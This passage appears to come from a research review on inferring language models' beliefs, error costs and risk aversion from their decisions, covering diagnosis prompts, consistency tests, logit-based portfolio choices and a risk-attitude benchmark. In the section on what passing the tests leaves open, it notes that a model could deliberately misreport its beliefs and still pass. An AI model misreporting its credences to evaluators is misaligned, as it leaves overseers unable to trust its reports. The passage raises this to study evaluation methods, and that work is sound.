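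P(a) = exp(−L_a/β) / Σ exp(−L_j/β),

where β is the noise parameter. They then fitted the costs by maximum likelihood.

The decisions can identify only the ratios between the costs, because doubling all three costs and β leaves every L/β, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. The researchers therefore set β to 1 and reported c_FN/c_FP and c_D/c_FP. The overall size of the fitted costs reflects only how regular the decisions were.

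Fitting the costs requires a value for p, and the researchers used the probability the model had stated. Any systematic error in that number biases the fitted costs. For example, suppose a model can't defer and diagnoses whenever its credence is above 0.4, which implies that a false negative costs it 1.5 times as much as a false positive. If the model always reports half its credence, the researcher will see it switch at a stated probability of 0.2 and infer a ratio of 4. The model will appear to have a strong aversion to missed diagnoses when it has only understated its probabilities.

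The researchers ran two checks on how errors in the stated probabilities affect the fitted costs. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5 per cent, and averaging five reports per patient changed it by less than 2 per cent. Scatter in the reports therefore matters little, but neither check could detect a model that understates every probability, because random errors go in both directions and averaging preserves a constant bias.

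### How well the fitted costs describe the decisions

The researchers measured consistency by counting how often a model's decision had the lowest expected cost. The first column of the table uses costs the model stated when asked. The other columns use costs fitted to its decisions under three different prompts.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted, ordinary prompt | Fitted, own probability in the prompt | Fitted, instructed costs in the prompt |
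|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 77% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the stated costs do, except for Llama, where the gap is small. Fitting the costs to these same decisions gives them an advantage, but probably a modest one because there are only three parameters.

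A model can score high without weighing costs against probabilities. In several settings the models almost always deferred, and the fitted cost of deferral was close to zero. A cost that low predicts constant deferral perfectly, but we can then learn almost nothing from the decisions about how the model compares false negatives with false positives. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 99 per cent on diabetes with its fitted costs and zero with its stated ones, as we would expect if it had deferred on nearly every patient. It would help to compare each score with that of a rule that always predicts the model's most common decision.

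All the models stated a higher ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs than their decisions implied. The researchers conclude that models can't reliably describe the objectives behind their decisions. However, the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be" in a clinical decision support system. A model could answer that sensibly without describing its own behaviour, so part of the gap may be between what models recommend and what they do. When the prompt asked about a specific patient, the stated and implied ratios matched slightly better for Llama and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but worse for DeepSeek.

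The researchers also told the models which costs to use and fitted the costs again. The fitted cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. They landed close to the target most often for GPT-5 with high reasoning, fell short most often for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and overshot most often for Llama. They moved in the wrong direction most often for DeepSeek.

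The fitted costs had some predictive value. For each setting, the researchers calculated how much a model's losses would fall if it fully adopted the instructed costs and kept its stated probabilities. The correlation between this prediction and the actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they instead used costs fitted to the decisions the model made after the instruction. Because those costs were fitted to the same decisions that produced the improvement, the higher correlation shows that the cost model describes the decisions well, but not that it could have forecast them.

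### Adding a probability changes the costs

The most important result for joint estimation comes from a smaller change to the prompt, which added the model's own stated probability, taken from the separate conversation, to the description of the patient. The models became more decisive, and the fitted cost of deferral rose relative to the cost of a false positive. The addition should have made no difference if the stated probability was the model's credence and the model's costs were stable.

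Adding the true probability had a similar effect. The researchers predicted how much each model would gain from it if the model's costs stayed the same, and the predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual gains (−0.26). When they also let the costs change to fit the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75.

This is direct evidence against the transfer assumption in one setting. The patient and the options were the same in both blocks, yet stating a probability changed the fitted costs, and that is the one difference between the blocks that a designer can't remove. A researcher who fitted costs to the prompts with probabilities and applied them to the prompts without would have predicted fewer deferrals than the models made. A joint fit would then have had to distort the credences to explain the extra deferrals.

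The wording of the question may be partly responsible. "Can you make a decision?" could mean "Do you have enough information?", and a stated probability is information. If the models interpreted it that way, they would decide more often even if the cost they assigned to deferring stayed the same. A bet with a fixed payment for declining is less ambiguous, so the effect could be smaller there.

### Testing a stated probability without assuming a utility function

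Yamin and colleagues consider any assumption about a language model's utilities hard to justify. In the February study, they therefore looked for properties that the model's decisions should have whatever its utilities are, and did not estimate costs.

The first property is that decisions should contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the stated probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.30, and 30 of them have the condition. The model diagnoses 50 patients and rules the condition out for the other 50. If 0.30 is its credence for every patient, each group should contain about 15 sick patients. If there are instead 20 among those it diagnosed and 10 among the rest, its decisions must reflect some information that its stated probabilities left out. Those probabilities are calibrated in both cases, so checking calibration wouldn't reveal the problem.

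Risk aversion can't explain a failure of this test. A risk-averse model might diagnose fewer of the 100 patients, but if it had the same credence for all of them, risk aversion wouldn't make it diagnose the sick ones more often than the healthy ones. Yamin and colleagues prove that this also holds under prospect theory, in which agents can weight probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The test therefore doesn't need a lottery block.

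The second property is that choices should move in one direction as the stated probability rises. Suppose a model that cannot defer diagnoses 20 per cent of patients at a stated probability of 0.2, 60 per cent at 0.5 and 40 per cent at 0.8. No pair of error costs can explain both the rise and the fall.

Deferral complicates this test because a model may reasonably defer most often when its stated probability is in the middle of the range. The researchers therefore score each action by how much more valuable it is when the patient has the condition than when the patient doesn't. The average score should then rise with the stated probability. In the example below, ruling out scores 0, deferring scores 0.75 and diagnosing scores 1.

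| Stated probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |

A computer searches for the scores that make the smallest increase between neighbouring rows as large as possible. Here that increase, called the margin, is 0.325. A negative margin means no set of scores works.

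Because the search assumes nothing about utilities, it also allows scores that make little medical sense. For example, a model would pass even if it diagnosed the condition less often when its stated probability was higher, because its choices could fit scores that favor wrong diagnoses.

### How large the violations were

In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test found some dependence between decisions and outcomes after accounting for the stated probability. To measure the size of this dependence, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error, along with the average margin from the second test.

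| Model | Reduction in prediction error | 95 per cent interval | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5 | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1 | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5 | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3 | 0.074 |

The results differed widely between tasks. Adding the decision reduced the error for heart disease by 16 per cent on average, and by 22 per cent for DeepSeek, but the average reduction for fever was only 2 per cent. The reduction was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 combinations.

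The choices passed the second test more easily. The margin was clearly positive in nine combinations and indistinguishable from zero in six. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the test, with a margin of −0.011. Diabetes had the smallest margins, probably because some models' decisions hardly varied from patient to patient.

Rescaling the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies didn't remove the dependence on outcomes. This is expected because rescaling gives every patient with a stated probability of 0.30 the same new probability, so it can't separate the sick patients among them from the healthy ones.

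At least two less interesting explanations could account for the failures of the first test, and one is noise. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same patient, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a report is a noisy reading of a stable credence, a decision based on that credence will contain information that the report lacks, even though the model has concealed nothing.

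A model's costs may also vary between patients. A model might consider a missed diagnosis worse for hospital inpatients, and so diagnose them more often than other patients at the same credence. Inpatients are also more likely to be sick. The researchers assume that costs don't vary in this way, since costs that could vary freely with the patient would explain any pattern of decisions. They treat any part of the decisions that predicts the outcome as part of the model's belief. In medicine, however, it is quite plausible that costs depend on the patient.

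Any of these explanations is a reason not to treat a single stated probability as the credence in joint estimation. If the decisions depend on something the stated probability leaves out, a researcher who fixes p at the stated value will attribute the effect of that omission to noise or to costs. It is safer to treat the stated probability as one imperfect measurement of π and fit it jointly with the decisions.

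### What passing the tests leaves open

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two properties are all that can be tested without assumptions about utilities. If a model's decisions have both, some nearly rational agent that held the stated probabilities could have produced the same data. The researchers describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify" the model's report of its beliefs than to proving it, and note that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting them.

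Even a model that simply reports half its credence every time would pass both tests. Patients to whom it assigns the same credence still get the same report, so its decisions contain no information beyond the report, and it still makes the diagnosis more often as the reported number rises. Any other distortion that keeps the credences in order would pass too. The tests can therefore support using stated probabilities to rank patients, but they can't show that a stated probability of 0.30 reflects a credence of 0.30. The costs in the May study depend on stated probabilities matching credences, as does any correction for risk aversion.

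A practical objection is that the tests can reject a stated probability without supplying a better one. A developer who learns that Llama's probabilities leave out relevant information still doesn't know what credence to use for a given patient.

Smolin and Wilder offer a partial answer. For each case, they collected three stated probabilities and 13 decisions from a model, then inferred the single credence that best explained all 16 answers. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90 per cent as well as a credence inferred from all the remaining answers. Once the researchers accounted for the inferred credence, the decisions of highly capable models were only weakly related to the true outcome, at below 5 per cent on the researchers' relative measure. That figure isn't directly comparable with those in the February study, partly because the decision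 being tested was also used to infer the credence.

Combining answers this way reduces noise but doesn't correct errors of scale. Smolin and Wilder assume that a model's stated probability equals its credence on average, so if a model halved every probability it reported, its inferred credences would be halved too.

Some prompts in their experiment do provide evidence about the scale, because they told the model to act if the probability was at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent. A model that reported half its credence but used its full credence to decide would seem to act at half the instructed threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, acted at close to the instructed thresholds. This suggests that its stated probabilities and its decisions used the same scale, at least when the prompt told it how to decide.

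### Assigning the costs and knowing the probability

A third way to remove the confound is to tell the model which costs to use and give it evidence that determines the right probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues did this in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (September 2026), using tables of invented data. Each row recorded up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The model estimated the probability of the outcome for a new case and, in separate conversations, labeled the case positive or negative under nine pairs of error costs.

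The costs determine how likely the outcome must be for the positive label to be the better choice:

threshold = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

A false-positive cost of 3 and a false-negative cost of 7 give a threshold of 0.3. The nine thresholds ran from 0.1 to 0.9, like the house probabilities in the bingo-cage experiment, so the point where a model switches labels bounds its credence in the same way. If the model uses the assigned costs, the researcher doesn't need to correct for risk aversion.

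Because the true probability is known, the researchers can also divide a model's avoidable loss into two parts. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, both errors cost 5 and the model reports 0.4. The positive label has an expected cost of 2 and the negative label 3, but a model acting on its report would choose the negative label. The avoidable loss from that choice is 1, which Sun and colleagues call belief loss. The second part, the optimization residual, is the model's actual avoidable loss minus its belief loss. It is 0 if the model picks the negative label and −1 if it picks the positive label. A negative residual means that the decision was better than the report implied, which suggests that the model used a different credence to make it.

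The next table shows the results for the hardest version, which has five features. The researchers scaled the losses so that the largest possible loss is 1. The last column gives the share of cases in which the nine decisions implied a single switching point.

| Model | Total loss | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Single switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 100% |
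| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 44.5% |

With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no costly errors when they could reason. For the stronger models in the table, the credences implied by their decisions were close to their stated probabilities. This agreement is better evidence than a pass on the February tests, because assigning costs makes it possible to compare the two numerically.

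But even in invented data, the "known" probability depends on an assumption. Sun and colleagues generated the outcomes so that only the number of active features mattered, but they didn't tell the models this, so a model could reasonably use only the earlier rows that matched the new case exactly. When the researchers took the outcome frequency in those rows as the correct probability, the total loss for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning fell from 0.021 to about zero, which means most of its apparent belief loss had come from a different but defensible reading of the data.

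The method also fails if a model doesn't use the assigned costs. To test whether GPT-5.5 used them, the researchers gave it its own stated probability, without the data, and asked it only to choose a label. Its choice matched the probability and the costs every time with medium reasoning, but only 88 per cent of the time without reasoning. A switching point measured without reasoning would therefore be an unreliable measure of credence, even though the costs were explicit.

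GPT-5 had followed instructed costs much less faithfully in the May study. It was an older model, and its task included deferral and required medical knowledge. The May prompt included an instruction to consider a loss function, whereas Sun and colleagues told their model to choose the label with the lower expected cost. Their instruction makes the decisions easier to interpret, but it also removes the model's own attitude to risk from the experiment. We therefore can't infer from the results how cautious the model would be if nobody had assigned it any costs.

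Training can also weaken the link between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a hail-warning task. Rewarding good decisions reduced its total loss by 0.184 but its belief loss by only 0.020, while rewarding accurate probabilities reduced its belief loss by 0.125 but its total loss by only 0.024. After either kind of training, it would be risky to assume that the model's stated probability explains its decision.

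An evaluator could combine the methods to estimate both the model's credences and its own preferences. Its decisions under assigned costs would give the credence for each case, and its decisions about the same cases without assigned costs would then reveal its utilities. This works only if the credence stays the same when the costs appear in the prompt, which isn't guaranteed. In the May study, repeated reported probabilities under the same prompt typically differed by 0.09 to 0.11, but adding a cost function to the probability question moved the reports by 0.11 to 0.22, with the largest shifts for Llama and DeepSeek.

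Small open models have the same problem. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence fixed and varied only the costs and the wording of the decision. The models changed their stated probabilities once payoffs appeared, and often acted against the probability they had just given. Training them to keep their original probability and choose the action it implied made them substantially more coherent, including on subjects and wordings that weren't in the training data. But a model trained this way has learned to apply the costs in the prompt, so its decisions under those costs would reveal its credences more clearly than its own risk attitude.

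## Portfolio choices: reading risk aversion from a model's logits

To measure a model's own risk attitude, a researcher has to let the model make the trade-off instead of assigning the costs. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this by asking twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Their study covers only the first stage of the two-block design because it includes no bets on uncertain events. But for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, they could measure how strongly a model favoured an option without sampling its choices.

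### From logits to choices

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Softmax has the same form as the logit rule in the election experiment, with logits in place of expected utilities and the sampling temperature, τ, in place of the noise parameter. If the prompt asks for A or B, the log odds of A over B are (u_A − u_B)/τ, where u_A and u_B are their logits.

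Economists derive the logit rule by assuming that a person adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token from a model is likewise equivalent to adding an independent Gumbel shock, multiplied by τ, to each logit and picking the token with the largest total.

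An analyst with access to the logits can therefore measure the strength of a preference in a single pass. If A's logit is 6 higher than B's, a model at a temperature of 1 picks B about once in 400 runs. If the gap is 10, it picks B about once in 22,000. Buchanan and Foster sampled the closed models 20 times on each estimation prompt, and 20 samples would usually all be A in both cases.

The equivalence is only formal, however, and doesn't show that logits are utilities. A model asked whether A (Paris) or B (Lyon) is the capital of France also has a logit for each answer, but the gap between the logits has nothing to do with how much the model values either city. To get from logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that each option's logit equals its utility multiplied by a scale κ, plus a constant shared by all the options in the prompt. They also assume that κ is the same for every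 prompt, and only the data can support these assumptions.

Noise also means something different here, because the logits for a given prompt are fixed. If a utility function doesn't predict them exactly, the utility function is wrong. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a logit model to choices made at a temperature of zero, and treats the noise as unobserved differences between the dilemmas. A noise parameter fitted to sampled choices can mix this kind of error with sampling randomness, whereas a researcher with access to the logits can separate the two.

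### The portfolios and the estimates

Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected annual return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. The model had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Expected returns ranged from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 per cent. The seven open-weight models each received 680 pairs, and the five closed models each received 400. Every pair appeared twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Newer models have surpassed all twelve.

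Buchanan and Foster used a quadratic utility function, which gives a portfolio the value

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ².

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, R is the average squared return, and β measures risk aversion. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, while B has an expected return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. R is then 125 for A and 1,000 for B, so B's expected return is 5 points higher and its R is 875 higher. An investor prefers A if β is above 5/875, or about 0.0057.

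For the open-weight models, the researchers fitted the logit gap between the two options to

gap = κ × Δμ − κβ × ΔR,

where Δ is the difference between the portfolios. Dividing the second slope by the first and reversing the sign gives β. For the closed models, they fitted the same expression to sampled choices by maximum likelihood.

The last column of the table converts β to relative risk aversion so that we can compare it with r. This conversion is our own. It applies at a return of zero and assumes the investor owns nothing outside the portfolio.

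| Model | β | κ | Approximate relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 1.48 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.8 |
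| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.31 | 0.6 |

All twelve models were risk-averse, and β varied nearly fourfold. Only the first four would choose portfolio A in the example above. The prompt didn't include the investor's total wealth, and the models' relative risk aversion would be twice as high if the portfolio were only half of it. A researcher would have to settle what share of the investor's wealth the portfolio represents before using any of these estimates to correct a bet in dollars.

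The prompts also gave only means and standard deviations, not probabilities, so a model might have been repeating conventional advice about volatile investments rather than weighing possible outcomes. The quadratic function is also odd in that more money lowers utility once the return exceeds 1/(2β), which is about 44 per cent for Ministral. Many of the riskier portfolios could easily exceed that return.

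The models differ much more in κ than in β. One extra point of utility, equivalent to one percentage point of return at the same R, multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 4.4 for Gemma 4 and by 1.04 for the smaller Llama. Two models can therefore rank portfolios similarly but choose very differently when sampled.

For the open-weight models, the quadratic function explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the logit gaps when the researchers selected pairs of portfolios that differed widely in return and risk, but only 48 to 71 per cent when they drew pairs at random. The random pairs also gave a higher κ for every model, by 7 to 47 per cent, which suggests that logit gaps level off when portfolios are far apart. This is evidence against a constant κ. The estimates of β changed less, by at most about 12 per cent.

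### Six tests of consistency

Before interpreting β as a preference, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the choices were consistent enough to come from one utility function. A perfect score on each test is 1.

| Test | Requirement | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the listed labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.000–0.836 |
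| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk wins | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | A portfolio that gradually improves passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

The continuity scores don't show that the model's preferences change gradually. The researchers started with a portfolio the model ranked below a reference portfolio, changed it in steps into one the model ranked above the reference, and checked that the preference reversed among the intermediate steps. A model whose preference jumped suddenly halfway through would also pass this test.

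The two weakest results concern features that shouldn't affect the choice. Given two identical portfolios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite almost always chose the same label. The best score, 0.836 for the smaller Llama, corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42 between the two labels.

Position can greatly change the strength of a preference without changing which option the model prefers. In the main fit for the larger Qwen model, being listed first added about 1.38 to an option's logit, the same effect as 2.2 extra points of return. If one portfolio is better by 5 points of utility, the model would choose it 99 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 86 per cent when it is listed second. If the advantage is only one point, the model would favour whichever portfolio is listed first.

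The experiment shows the same pattern. Position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14 per cent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 per cent of those between portfolios the model valued about equally. Buchanan and Foster remove the effect by taking half the difference between the logit gaps in the two orders. This cancels any bonus for the first position that is the same in both orders, even if it differs from pair to pair.

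Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the first two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15, and the smaller Llama's 0.920 to a change of about 17 per cent. Even large changes in the odds needn't alter the ranking, because odds that start at 1,000 to 1 still favour the same option by about 67 to 1 after a fifteenfold drop.

The test also penalizes models with a high κ. Dividing each change in log odds by the model's κ gives a shift equivalent to roughly two points of return for Gemma 4 and four for Llama. By this measure, the third portfolio changed Llama's valuations more than Gemma 4's, although Llama had the best score on the test.

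These distortions matter because β comes from the sizes of the logit gaps as well as their signs. If a change in the prompt doubled every gap, both slopes would double and β would stay the same. But if it stretched the gaps mainly for pairs that differ in risk, β would rise even if every choice stayed the same. Buchanan and Foster did not estimate β from the prompts with three portfolios, so we don't know which kind of change the third portfolio caused.

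Rewording the prompt changed β for some models. When the prompt listed the same figures in a compact format, the smaller Llama's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, a shift from strong risk aversion to near risk neutrality. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, while Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. The standard error for Llama under the original wording was only 0.0004, which greatly understates the uncertainty about how the model would choose under another prompt.

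A researcher using logits in a betting block can rely less on preference strength by looking for switching points. For each sure amount, the researcher would run the prompt once in each order and average the two logit gaps to remove the effect of position. The sure amount at which the averaged gap reaches zero is the certainty equivalent, whatever the value of κ. Finding it takes a few passes rather than hundreds of samples, so this method keeps the main advantage of logits.

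The advantage shrinks if the model reasons first, because the final logits then depend on the reasoning it happened to produce. In four small models, asking for reasoning raised β in some cases and lowered it in others, and made the position effect larger. The providers of most leading closed models also don't reveal the logits.

### When two values of r fit the same choices

The predicted chance of choosing a risky option should fall as risk aversion, r, rises. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that in standard logit models this chance can fall and then rise again. The problem is in the choice model, so having the language model's logits does not remove it.

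An example from Apesteguia and Ballester's 2015 working paper offers a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use the power function divided by 1−r, which also works for r above 1. With the noise parameter fixed at 1, we calculate that the chance of choosing the gamble changes as follows:

| r | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
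| 0 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 1.15 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |

A person who takes the gamble a quarter of the time could therefore have an r of 0.5 or 1.15. The more risk-averse person prefers the sure $5, but the utility function also shrinks as r rises, so the difference in utility between the two options eventually becomes small compared with the noise. The predicted choices then move back towards 50/50.

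Apesteguia and Ballester prove that every pair of a riskier and a safer gamble has this problem above some value of r, under both the power function and its exponential counterpart, unless one gamble is better whatever the person's risk attitude. A model that adds the random shock to r instead of to utility avoids the problem. Using data from 253 people, they estimated an average r of 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with this alternative. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

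Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by choosing a utility function in which β enters linearly. The advantage of a safer portfolio over a riskier one then grows linearly with β, so for a given κ the chance of choosing the riskier one always falls as β rises. The drawback is that the function is quadratic and behaves oddly at high returns.

Contextual noise, the correction used in the election experiment, solves the problem only for some lotteries. It works for a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two prizes, one larger than that amount and one smaller. In the example above, with that experiment's noise of 0.07, it predicts that a person with r = 0.5 takes the gamble 23 per cent of the time, and a person with r = 1.15 less than 1 per cent. But Apesteguia and Ballester give a pair of gambles over five prizes where, even with the correction, the chance of choosing the riskier one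 is higher at r = 0.9 than at r = 0.7. A battery of choices between sure amounts and two-prize gambles is therefore safer than one that uses more complicated lotteries.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think the warning goes too far. They point out that a stronger aversion to risk doesn't always mean a stronger preference for the safer gamble. An extremely cautious person looks almost only at the worst outcome, and so is nearly indifferent between two gambles with the same worst outcome. On this view, such a pair is a poor way to measure risk aversion.

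Estimating the noise along with r also helps, because the noise parameter can shrink when the utility differences do. *REDRUM* (Conte and Hey, 2026) finds that the problem then arises only under restrictive assumptions, such as a single noise level for tasks with different scales. This is another reason to give lotteries and bets separate noise parameters.

### Installing a known risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also trained the smaller Llama model to have a chosen risk attitude. For each training pair, they calculated the logit gap implied by a target β and adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer to that value. They also penalized position bias and changes caused by a third portfolio during training. They then estimated β from pairs the model hadn't seen in training.

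| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The paper states that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but each is more than three standard errors from its estimate. The differences are still too small to matter in practice.

The result shows that training can install a risk attitude and that the estimator can recover it. It is weaker evidence for the estimates from untrained models, because the training forced the logits into the form the estimator assumes. An accurate β also doesn't guarantee consistent choices. In an earlier version without most of the extra penalties, the estimates of β also matched their targets, but the models scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on the third-portfolio test.

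Researchers could test the correction for bets on a model whose risk attitude is known. They could train two copies of one model on lotteries, the first with r = 0 and the second with r = 0.5, without teaching either anything new about the events in the betting block. The copies should have the same credences. If that credence is 0.60 for some event, the first should value a $100 ticket at $60 and the second at $36, and the correction should recover 0.60 from both prices. If the second copy also answers $60, its trained attitude hasn't carried over to the bets, and the correction would wrongly give 0.77. Researchers could detect this disagreement between the corrected credences without knowing the true credence, though using events with known probabilities would also show whether both copies were wrong.

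The trained attitude may not carry over. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained six small models on lottery choices generated from known utility functions, including power functions with r = 0.71, r = 1 and r = −5. With the better of two training methods, the models matched 85 to 98 per cent of new choices generated from those power functions. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, however, the training changed their answers about money much more than their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life.

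The two copies might still pass, because bets for money on uncertain events are closer to the training lotteries than health questions are. A pass would show that the correction works when a model has one stable risk attitude, but an untrained model may not have one.

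## How risk attitudes change with wording, payoff and beneficiary

Correcting a bet requires a value of r, but a model's measured r can change when a researcher rewords the lottery, offers a different kind of payoff or names a different beneficiary. Mikaelson and colleagues measured these changes in a benchmark that keeps the odds at 50-50 and varies almost everything else. The research organisation Rethink Priorities published it in November 2026.

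### Rewording one gamble

In the base prompt, the model chooses between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 in steps of one, and the model faces each of the 11 choices 50 times. The researchers fit a curve to how often the model takes the sure amount, and the certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

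A risk-neutral model has a certainty equivalent of 10, but the fitted value is usually about 9.5, because the model gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10, and the fitted curve crosses halfway between. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. But a switch between 9 and 10 is compatible with any r from 0 to 0.13. If a model valued a $1 ticket at a sure 40 cents, that range of r would put its credence anywhere from 0.40 to 0.45. Smaller steps between the sure amounts would narrow that range.

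The researchers varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether the 11 choices appeared together or separately, and whether the model explained its reasoning. They also wrote 37 structural variants, which present the same information differently. Some give the odds as decimals or as "5 in 10 times", some put the options in a table, and others imitate a legal contract or a game show. All but one of the 31 semantic variants add a sentence to the base prompt stating, for example, that most people choose the certain amount, that a poker group will see the answer, or that it is a Tuesday.

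Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for the later GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. This puts r at about 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.07 for GPT-5.6, and the step size alone could explain GPT-5.6's value. The smaller models changed less regularly from version to version, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of risk neutrality.

The next table covers four frontier models, with all values in tokens. The first row gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent under repeated sampling, and the other rows give the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents.

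| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four, although one sentence in the paper says the opposite. The figures for the structural and semantic variants exclude the most deviant fifth of the wordings, so the full range could be wider.

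For Opus 5, the largest gap came from showing the choices together rather than separately. If its certainty equivalent were 9.1 tokens in one format and 1.46 tokens lower in the other, r would be 0.12 and 0.28 respectively. A price of 40 cents would imply a credence of 0.45 or 0.52, depending only on the format.

### Raising the stakes

In the test of stakes, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality at every stake. The four frontier models in this test all became more cautious as the stakes rose. The table shows how much expected value they gave up to avoid the gamble, and our conversion of that amount to r.

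| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 to 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 to 1.9 |

The implied changes in r are large, although the percentages look modest because the two payoffs are fairly close together. With the power function, an agent gives up the same percentage at every stake, so no single r can describe any of these four models. The expo-power function from the election experiment would be a better starting point because it allows risk aversion to rise with the amount. At the highest stakes, three of the models have an r above 1, where the formula for a sure price doesn't work.

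GPT-5.6 and Gemini had been almost perfectly stable when the researchers reworded the 20-token gamble. Stability under rewording therefore doesn't mean a model will have the same r when the amounts change.

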